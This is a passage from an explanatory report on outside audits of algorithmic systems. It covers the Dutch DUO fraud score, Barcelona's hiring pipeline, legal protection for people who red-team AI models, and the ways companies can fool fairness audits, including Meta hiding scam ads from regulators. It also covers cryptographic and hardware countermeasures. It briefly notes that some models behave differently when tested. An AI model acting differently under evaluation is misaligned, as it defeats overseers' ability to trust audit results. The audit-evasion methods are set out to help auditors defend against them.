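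The score ran from 0 to 180 and used only students' type of education, age, and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher, and DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. Staff then decided whom to investigate, and the investigation often included a home visit. The score did not use ethnicity or nationality.

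Journalists uncovered the problem in 2023 using what was in effect donated data, from 32 lawyers who had defended accused students. In 97% of the lawyers' 376 cases, the student had ethnic minority roots, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. This was weak evidence about the score itself, because students who hire lawyers may differ from other accused students. Still, the education minister responded by halting the algorithm on 23 June 2023 and commissioning an investigation, as Verfassungsblog's *A Scandal on AI in Administration, Again* (2023) recounts. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the accountancy firm PwC, which carried out the investigation, concluded that DUO's system had led to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

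The non-profit Algorithm Audit measured the disparity with data that journalists did not have. DUO supplied its records, and the national statistics office supplied the number of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. The office released only grouped figures, so the auditors never learned any individual's background.

In a second audit, reported in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an auditor could have spotted the problem without data on migration background. Their software repeatedly splits students into clusters by education, age and distance to find clusters in which the algorithm labelled unusually many students high risk. It divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The researchers then used the grouped figures to estimate how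 many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational, living near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University only, typically living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The method found the right students without the sensitive data, which is useful because privacy law often keeps such data from auditors. It cannot establish discrimination by itself, since someone still has to find out who is in a suspicious cluster and whether the agency had a good reason to select them. The researchers could not test how well the score predicted fraud across the whole population, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students.

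The table also suggests that the score was only part of the problem. If the algorithm labelled students within each cluster high risk at the same rate whatever their background, it labelled about 28% of students with a non-European background high risk, compared with 18% of the others. That is a serious disparity, but students with a non-European background would still make up only about a quarter of everyone labelled high risk, compared with 97% of the lawyers' cases. Some of the difference may come from who hired a lawyer. Much of it probably arose after the scoring, when staff chose whom to visit and what to accept as proof. Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports that the discrimination worsened at every stage of the process. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed the discrimination added after the scoring.

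The consequences were unusually large. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants. It later added an €80 million compensation scheme, half of it for administration. About 10,000 students whom DUO fined or ordered to repay money can receive €2,000 each, and another 12,000 who had a visit from inspectors but lost no money can receive €500. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the discrimination made DUO's evidence against them unlawful. The algorithm had scored more than 350,000 students over eleven years by the time the minister stopped it.

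### An employment agency in Barcelona

In Barcelona, auditors could examine the human steps as well as the software. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studied Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, which matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered seven stages of this process, from the employer's vacancy to the handover of the shortlist. It used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

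Overall, the system produced similar results for men and women. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. Galdón-Clavell found larger gaps in some categories after splitting the data by type of job. For full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, and 1.03 for part-time jobs. Women also matched with lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records, either because the agency failed to reach them or because someone had removed them from the dataset.

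The auditors needed the agency's cooperation to see any of this, and they got it through an EU-funded research project, but they still could not see large parts of the process. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates to the auditors or to the agency that relies on it. The agency had kept no record of which search terms its analysts used or why they rejected anyone, and employers did not report what happened after they received a shortlist. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so some of the gap between men and women could reflect differences that an employer may lawfully consider. The audit shows where women fell behind but not whether the platform, the analysts or the candidates' own records were responsible.

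The gap shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the shortlisting rate for everyone roughly halved. Galdón-Clavell concludes that occasional audits are not enough and recommends continuous monitoring, possibly with help from outside evaluators. Her own firm, Eticas, audits algorithms, so it might benefit from that advice, but audits of 2017 alone and 2022 alone would have produced quite different findings. The paper reports no change that the agency or the vendor made in response to the audit.

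### Why some audits led to change

*Gender Shades* and the DUO investigation each produced a number that a newspaper reader could understand at once. Both received wide publicity, and in both cases somebody had the power to act on the result. Microsoft could retrain its product, and had a commercial reason to, because the audit ranked it alongside its competitors. The Dutch minister could order DUO to stop. Barcelona's results are more informative than either headline figure, but they are spread over many stages and salary bands. No single organisation controls every stage, because the agency cannot change TalentClue's ranking and the vendor cannot change how the agency's analysts work.

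Three cases cannot prove that these features cause success, especially since audits that changed something are easier to find than audits that did not. Researchers have more reason to write a follow-up when a company has responded, and journalists return to a story when a minister resigns or apologises. If 10 of 100 audits led to change, and somebody wrote up what happened after 8 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 90, a reader would find 13 accounts, 8 of them successes. The reader might conclude that outside audits work about 60% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Researchers also tend to choose systems that outsiders can test, so the record contains many publicly accessible products and few internal systems like DUO's.

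### Legal risks for people who test AI models

Researchers who test a commercial AI model face risks that people filing freedom-of-information requests do not. Terms of service written to prevent misuse also prohibit much of what safety testers do, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. The company can sue for breach of contract or, far more easily, close the researcher's account, which ends the audit without court review.

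American researchers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Act. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, says the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Someone checking a chatbot for racial bias, for instance, is not looking for a security flaw. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

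A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise researchers who follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues propose that it should cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would be protected only if they showed that they had met the conditions. Companies could make this promise in their own terms without waiting for a law.

The main objection to promising researchers that they won't be suspended is that a tester and an attacker may send the same prompts, so attackers could claim to be researchers. Attaching conditions to the promise reduces this danger, but someone must then decide who acted in good faith. In 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so either company could withdraw protection from a researcher who had embarrassed it. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the conditions on best practices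 from an outside standards body, which would leave less to the company's discretion.

Companies that adopt HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, launched in January 2026, agree not to sue good-faith researchers and to exempt their work from conflicting terms of service. If a third party sues, the companies also agree to tell others that the research was in good faith. The statement covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, so it could protect a bias audit. However, it does not explicitly commit companies to keeping researchers' accounts open, and it applies only to the adopting company's own systems and only to findings reported to that company.

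*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered outside researchers comprehensive protection.

There is little sign that this had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to June to compare nine companies' programmes for rewarding people who report flaws. The terms of such a programme show what a tester may do and say, although the programme is not a safe harbour.

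| Company | What testers can report | Protection or secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | Safe harbour for testers who act in good faith and follow all the rules |
| Google | Security flaws and abuse of AI products, including harmful actions by AI agents | Testers choose when to publish but must give notice |
| OpenAI | Ways around biological safeguards, in a programme that ran from April to June 2026 | Non-disclosure agreement |
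| Anthropic | Ways around biological safeguards, and security flaws | Private programme with a non-disclosure agreement |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws only | Findings confidential until xAI closes the report |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No public programme found | None found |

Meta is the only company whose safe harbour is mentioned in the index, and it covers only privacy and security research. OpenAI's safe harbour had gone further by 2024, when the Knight First Amendment Institute reported that it included academic research on model safety. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a broader public programme for problems such as attackers hijacking its AI agents. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the announcement makes no promise about lawsuits or account bans. CyberScoop names no AI developer that has adopted HackerOne's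 statement. On this evidence, researchers in 2026 have partial protection at Meta and perhaps OpenAI, but no leading developer clearly promises both not to sue them and not to close their accounts.

Non-disclosure agreements are a further difficulty. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, and OpenAI up to $25,000, to a tester who finds a way around its biological safeguards, and there are good reasons not to publish instructions that would help someone make a weapon. But OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications, so a tester who signs it cannot publicly compare the company with its competitors, as *Gender Shades* did, or reveal that it left a fault unrepaired.

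## What an auditor can measure, and how a company can falsify the result

Better legal protection would let more people test AI systems, but it would not make the test results reliable. An auditor who sees only a system's answers can get a wrong result by chance, because she tests a limited number of cases. The company can also falsify her result by answering her queries differently from its customers' queries. The arithmetic of a simple discrimination audit shows how large each problem can be.

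### The gap between two groups

Suppose a regulator sends a lender's model 400 loan applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and the model approves 110 of the men and 90 of the women. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, p₁ and p₀:

gap = p₁ − p₀ = 110/200 − 90/200 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The regulator chooses a tolerance, ε, and passes the lender if the gap is no larger than ε in either direction. The impact ratio in New York's audits divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them. The choice matters when approvals are rare. Rates of 5% and 4% give an impact ratio of 0.8, as do rates of 50% and 40%, but the gap is 1 percentage point in the first case and 10 in the second.

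Another 400 applications would have produced a somewhat different gap. If the auditor draws them at random, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of queries from each group. For this lender the margin is about 10 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from roughly zero to 20 points. To cut the margin to 2 points, the regulator would need about 4,800 applications from each group, 24 times as many, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample. The smaller group matters most. If 360 of the 400 applications came from men and 40 from women, the margin would be about 16 points.

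Extra queries do not help if they differ from the cases the system handles in practice. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) had a language model flag toxic online comments and divided the comments among 20 simulated auditors. When the auditors' comments were similar in make-up, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap spanned a range of 0.14. When the comments differed most, that range was 1.81 out of a possible 2, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Realistic queries are hard to obtain because medical records and job applications are confidential, and public test sets may not resemble them.

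### How few answers a company has to change

So far the lender has answered honestly. But regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, and the company may recognise the queries when they arrive. It can then keep its usual model for customers and change some of the answers it gives the auditor. (Some models behave differently under test without any such intervention, which is a separate problem.)

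Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove a lower limit on the number of answers, m, that a company must change to pass:

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

Here d is the true gap on the audit queries, ε is the tolerance, and n_min is the number of queries from the smaller group. The company rounds the result up to a whole number. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so no single change can close the gap by more than 1/n_min.

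With 200 queries per group, each changed answer closes the gap by half a point, so the lender can hide a 10-point gap by changing 20 answers. If it tells the regulator that it would approve 20 women it would really refuse, each group has 110 approvals and the gap disappears. With only 40 women in the audit, changing 4 answers would hide 10 points. When one group's sample is much smaller, the audit is less precise even if the lender answers honestly, and the lender can falsify the result by changing fewer answers.

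Demographic parity is the easiest fairness measure to falsify, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, because it depends only on outcomes, not on whether the decisions were right. A company does not need special tools to falsify it. The researchers' experiments used four standard methods for making an unfair model fairer, applied only to the audit queries.

A company that sees the audit data in advance can cheat without changing any answers, by building a model that does well on those data and badly on everything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit data and under 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind.

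All these researchers used public datasets and assumed a company determined to cheat, so their results show what a company could do but not how often companies do it.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

In one documented case, from 2024, scam ads were flooding Facebook and Instagram in Japan, and Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that the government would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Regulators were monitoring the problem by searching Meta's ad library, a public database of the ads on its platforms.

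The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a Reuters report of 31 December 2025, based on internal documents, about what Meta did next. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They repeatedly ran these searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, staff had gone four days without finding a scam ad. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule, though it may have had other reasons.

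Meta then added the tactic to its "general global playbook" (the documents' phrase) for regulators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. It also made its systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new search of the ad library, so an investigator's search could trigger the removal of the ads she was looking for.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said Meta removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

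Stone is right that the deleted ads were gone, whereas a lender that changes its answers to an auditor may not have changed how it treats applicants. But clean search results are good evidence about the whole platform only if Meta removes scam ads just as thoroughly where regulators do not search. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. If the company deletes only those 500, the regulators find nothing, but 95% of the scam ads remain. Reuters did not report how many were left in Japan, so we do not know how misleading the search results were. User reports are better evidence because Meta does not choose who complains, but Stone's figure for them comes from Meta and does not cover Japan separately.

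### Catching changed answers with check queries

An auditor can catch a company that changes its answers by including queries whose true answers she already knows. She might have sent the same queries earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company changes even one of these answers, she has caught it. Godinot and colleagues give the probability as

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

In this formula, n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the company changes, k is the number of check queries, and q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check query as one. Each check query exposes the company with probability qm/n, so the company escapes detection by all k of them with probability (1 − qm/n)^k.

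For the lender's 400 queries, the formula gives these chances of detection:

| Check queries (k) | 2 answers changed, q = 1 | 20 answers changed, q = 1 | 20 answers changed, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 10% | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 22% | 92% | 72% |

Twenty check queries would probably expose a lender that hid 10 points of a gap, but not one that hid 1 point. Missing the smaller amount matters less, because even if the lender answered honestly, an audit of this size could not distinguish a 1-point gap from no gap.

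The auditor can raise the overall chance of exposing the lender from 64% to about 85% by choosing the check queries carefully. To close its gap, the lender has to change refusals of women or approvals of men, which make up 220 of the 400 answers. If all 20 check queries come from those 220, each has a 1 in 11 chance of exposing the lender.

The method assumes that a changed answer proves dishonesty. That is reasonable for a credit model that always gives the same application the same score. But a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and a company may have updated its model since the auditor's first visit. The auditor would have to rule out both of these innocent explanations.

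### Keeping the auditor's knowledge and questions secret

If the auditor cannot learn what the system tells customers, she can compare the answers it gives her with correct ones she has collected herself. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who has a dataset of correctly labelled cases and becomes suspicious if the company's answers disagree with too many of the labels. She must keep the data secret, because the researchers prove that a company that knows what she expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest.

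Secrecy limits how much a company can cheat but doesn't prevent cheating. The researchers tested the method on photographs of celebrities and on US census records, from which models predicted whether a person had a job. A company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap it could hide shrank towards zero as the number of queries rose to 5,000. In the other tests, a company could still hide some of the gap at 5,000 queries. Models that haven't been manipulated nearly always agree about smiles, so a false answer is easy to spot. On harder tasks these models make many mistakes, so a company can pass off its false answers as ordinary errors. Lending poses a further difficulty because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

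Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's questions instead. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000 loan applications. The company records its answer to every one and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later. The auditor then picks 400 of the cases and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, so the company never learns which ones she chose. She sends an encrypted request, the company's computer combines it with the whole list of answers, and only she can decrypt the result.

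The lender has to change 100 answers to cut the gap by 10 points across 2,000 applications, half from each group, compared with 20 answers across 400. Both are 5% of the applications, and the detection formula depends on that share. Any gain in detection comes from the company not knowing what gap the auditor's sample will show, which leads a cautious cheat to reduce the gap further than the tolerance requires.

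The researchers calculate how many changes are enough for a company to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

Here d is the true gap across all the candidates and N_min is the size of the smaller group among them, while n_min still refers to the auditor's sample. The square root is the safety margin. For 200 queries per group and a 95% chance of passing, it is 21 points, about twice the sampling error calculated earlier for an audit of this size. The formula therefore probably overstates how many answers a company must change to cheat, and a company willing to accept a greater risk of failing can change fewer.

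The experimental results need the same caution. In a test on records of American criminal defendants, a company hiding half its racial gap had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in a hidden one. With 50 check queries and q = 0.8, the chance of detection was 68% in the ordinary audit and 90% in the hidden one. On a set of Twitter posts in which the smallest language group made up 8% of the candidates, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The chance of detection roughly doubled in most tests because the simulated company cut its gap to zero in the hidden audit and only by half in the ordinary one. A company willing to risk a smaller cut in the hidden audit would be harder to catch.

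The hidden audit takes little computing time. Fetching an answer took about 1 millisecond from the smallest database tested and 3.6 seconds from the largest, although the company must also run its model on every candidate. The regulator needs the power to make the company take part. She also needs check queries, because the company knows the 2,000 candidates and could treat all of them better than its customers.

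### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Some newer methods require the company to prove that it used the right model. The company first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret but makes any later swap detectable. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed model produced a certain result, without revealing the model.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine schemes of this kind and found six at least partly vulnerable to a company that sees the audit data before committing to a model. The mathematics in those schemes is sound, but it certifies the model's behaviour only on the audit data. They propose that the company commit first and the auditor then draw fresh data. In an accuracy audit with 10,000 fresh examples, a model that meets the error limit would pass, and one that exceeds it by more than 4 percentage points would fail, each with a probability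 of at least 99.9%. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes 40,000 examples. Once the company has seen the data, the auditor cannot reuse them.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) avoids test data by auditing the answers real customers received. Each customer's software sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the query and the answer, which reveals neither. The company later proves that the gap across all its recorded answers is within the tolerance. For a random sample, it also proves that the answers came from the committed model and match the customers' fingerprints. With 7,600 answers in that sample, a company that falsified the gap by 1 point would have about a 5 in a billion chance of going undetected. In the lender's audit with 20 check queries, the chance would be nine in ten.

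This adds about 0.23 seconds to each customer's query, and the audit of a simple model took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop. An earlier method needed nearly four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters. Size is still an obstacle. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the researchers estimate 9.7 seconds of extra computing per query, or about 112 days for a million queries. *FairZK* (2025) produced a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculated fairness from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on individual cases.

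Secure hardware is more practical for language models, which are far larger. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a statement of which software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the company loads its model into this environment, the auditor loads her tests, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware signs the result together with a fingerprint of the model. Customers can later check that their answers come from the audited model.

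The researchers tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expect secure graphics chips to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times that of normal use. Commercial services have begun to appear. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that lets outsiders verify which model and standing instructions it is running.

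Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the hardware's protection can be broken. SecurityWeek reports that an attack called TEE.fail works against the latest secure environments from Intel and AMD, and also breaks the check used to show that Nvidia's graphics chips are running securely. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access to the machine. That is a serious gap if the audited company owns the machine, so this kind of audit is more convincing on computers that somebody else controls.

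### Asking as an ordinary user

All these proofs and protocols need the company's cooperation. An auditor who doesn't have that cooperation can try to pose as a customer, since a company cannot give special answers to queries it does not recognise as part of an audit. But the company can easily notice a single account that sends 9,600 loan applications.

Biswas and colleagues therefore spread the work among many auditors, such as hospitals, employers and civil-society groups, each of which sends queries from its own records. To protect those records, each auditor shares only four numbers: how many queries it sent from each group, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap as one large audit. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps could give a quite different figure, because each auditor has a different mix of people.

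Auditors can falsify the result by inventing their counts. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, the true gap between comments about Christians and Muslims was 23 points, but two dishonest auditors were enough to bring the estimate within the tolerance. The researchers defend against this by collecting the counts over many rounds and giving less weight to any auditor whose new figures are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With this defence, models with large or moderate gaps never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the tolerance were harder to judge, since a small distortion could reverse the verdict. The defence also assumes that somebody has verified the auditors' identities and that the dishonest ones do not coordinate their lies.

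This approach works for a chatbot or a content filter that anyone can pay to use. If only a bank's own staff can access the software, the auditor has to rely instead on records of decisions about real applicants, from the bank or from the applicants themselves.

### What a sound measurement leaves open

Even if the regulator gets past all these obstacles and establishes that the lender approves men and women at the same rate, the lender might still charge women more interest. It might also choose the men carefully and the women at random, which would give equal approval rates while refusing many women who would have repaid. In Barcelona, overall results were similar for men and women, but other figures showed larger gaps, some of which may have had lawful causes. Secure hardware would have certified either the overall results or these more revealing figures.

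Biswas and colleagues note that an auditor could expose the lender's random choices by measuring gaps among people who deserve a favourable decision, but only if she knows the correct decision in each case. Somebody still has to decide which errors matter most, because cryptographic methods cannot.

An audit result can also go out of date. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that a company can change its model for the worse after a one-time audit. Commitments and secure hardware can reveal that the company has replaced the model, but not whether staff have begun to overrule it more often for one group. Even an unchanged model can produce a new gap when different people start to apply. Honest companies also update their models, and each update needs a new measurement. A lender that retrained its model every month would need 9,600 new applications each time to keep the margin of error at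 2 points, or about 115,000 a year.

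## Audits and researcher data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

In most of the audits described so far, the company decided what an outsider could see. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, takes some of that control away from the largest online platforms and search engines. They must assess the risks their services create for society, pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission enforces these duties itself and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company can settle a case before the final decision by making binding commitments.

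### Which services the law covers

The audit and data access duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. About 25 services are designated, including Facebook, TikTok, X, Google Search, AliExpress and Pornhub. Smaller platforms have lighter duties and answer to national regulators. A lender's credit model falls outside the Act however many people it scores, because the Act covers services that carry or find other people's content.

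Some companies dispute how the Commission counts their users. The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, argued that only about 30 million of its 83 million users should count, because the others had not seen the outside sellers' goods. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not tell the two groups apart. Amazon also lost a challenge to its designation, and Peers reports that both companies have appealed.

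The list now includes one stand-alone AI chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, which the Commission designated on 31 August 2026 along with Reddit and Roblox. All three had declared that they had passed the threshold. ChatGPT must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission classed it as a search engine. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, calls this classification odd and attributes it to the chatbot's new search functions and the lack of a category for very large AI services.

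The choice of category leaves open how far OpenAI's duties extend beyond ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. People also use the chatbot without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. OpenAI clearly has to assess the risks when a teenager asks ChatGPT for this week's news about a diet drug, which probably triggers a search. If she instead talks to it for months about her weight, which may not trigger one, OpenAI has to assess the risks only if the chat function counts as one of the "related systems" that the Act also covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that it does.

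If OpenAI's auditor takes a full year from January 2027 to audit ChatGPT, and the company then takes all the time it is allowed to publish the report, outsiders will first be able to read it in spring 2028.

### Yearly risk assessments and audits

Article 34 of the Act requires each designated service to assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Article 35 then requires the service to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. Unlike New York's hiring law, which prescribes a ratio to calculate, the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk and largely lets the service choose its own measures.

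A video platform might, for example, identify a risk that its feed will lead unhappy teenagers from one self-harm video to the next. It would rate how likely and severe the harm is, and might decide to stop recommending such videos to anyone under 18. An auditor must then judge whether the platform assessed the risk diligently and whether its measure meets the standard in Article 35.

Under Article 37, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous year, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. In the first round, the accountancy firm EY audited Meta and Google, and KPMG audited TikTok. Auditors have a right to access all relevant data and the company's premises, and the company must answer their questions. Auditors of hiring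 software in New York have far less access.

For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company complied, which the Commission's audit rules define as a high but not absolute level of assurance. "Positive with comments" means the auditor found compliance but recommends improvements. A negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with one faulty form can therefore receive the same overall opinion as a platform that fails throughout, so the conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

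If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The auditor cannot impose a penalty, and a negative opinion does not automatically lead to one. The company must publish the risk assessment, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but it may remove confidential information. The first group of platforms finished their risk assessments in August 2023, but the public could not read them until November 2024, when some of the services had already changed.

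*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) examines the latest round of reports, which companies had not finished publishing by 1 December. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adult users' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. So an auditor can find against the company that pays it, but the company can continue without changing anything until the Commission acts.

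Generative AI now appears throughout the assessments, although companies still define the risk in ways that suit them. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. In its assessment, X acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it treats such imagery mostly as material that people create elsewhere and then post on X. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on TikTok, and without the total nobody can calculate how much the labelling missed.

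The Commission has begun to check such assessments against its own evidence. On 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram or taken effective measures against it. Millions of these ads had been seen billions of times in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the evidence suggests that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, but if it stands, the four assessments did little to reduce a risk that Meta had identified in them. On the same platforms, Meta had deleted scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to search for.

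### Testing what the algorithm does

Part of the trouble may be how auditors examine algorithms. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Sara Solarova and colleagues compared audit reports on three duties: the ban on using profiles of minors to target ads at them, transparency about recommender systems (the software that picks and ranks posts), and the ban on targeting ads with sensitive data such as religion or health. They found that auditors' methods were inconsistent and often lacked technical depth. An auditor who only reads a policy and interviews the engineers can establish what the company meant the system to do, but not whether the system does something else.

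Solarova and colleagues propose behavioural tests with simulated users. To test the ban on profiling minors, an auditor might create 100 accounts with a stated age of 16, then use half to watch football videos for a week and half to watch make-up tutorials. All 100 accounts then play the same neutral videos while the auditor records 200 ads on each, so the video on screen cannot explain a difference in the ads. If sports ads make up 12% of the total in both groups, the auditor has found no sign of profiling. If they make up 30% in the football group and 5% in the make-up group, the platform is probably using the accounts' viewing history to choose their ads.

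She should run the same test with adult accounts, for which the platform may lawfully personalise most ads. If the adults' ads do not differ between the groups either, a week of videos is probably too little for the platform to personalise ads, and finding no difference for the minors does not show that it leaves their ads unpersonalised.

Auditors could use similar tests to check the duty to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Two accounts with different histories should receive much the same posts once both have switched to it. But *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of the EU's privacy regulators, add that the platform should stop collecting data to profile the user while that feed is on. Test accounts cannot detect whether it has stopped, so the auditor needs the company's records and someone who can read its code.

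Behavioural tests have weaknesses besides the thin histories of simulated users. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Matej Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits that had used simulated accounts. They found that changes to the platform made this difficult and that results often held only for a short time. This is a good reason to test continuously, and it weakens a yearly report that rests on one round of tests. An auditor under Article 37 could ask the platform to exempt test accounts from its bot defences, but the platform could then identify those accounts and treat them better than others.

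The largest risks in Article 34 are also the hardest to simulate. Researchers can use a program to test whether a feed promotes a candidate's videos, but not whether real voters watched them, believed them or passed them on. Studying that requires data about real users, which for years researchers could get only on the company's terms.

### When Facebook chose the data

Two American professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, set up Social Science One in 2018 as a partnership between academics and Facebook. It was meant to let outsiders study the platform's effect on elections without Facebook disclosing anyone's private details. After almost two years of legal and technical delays, Facebook released a large dataset on the web links people had shared and viewed. To protect privacy, it grouped the figures and added random noise.

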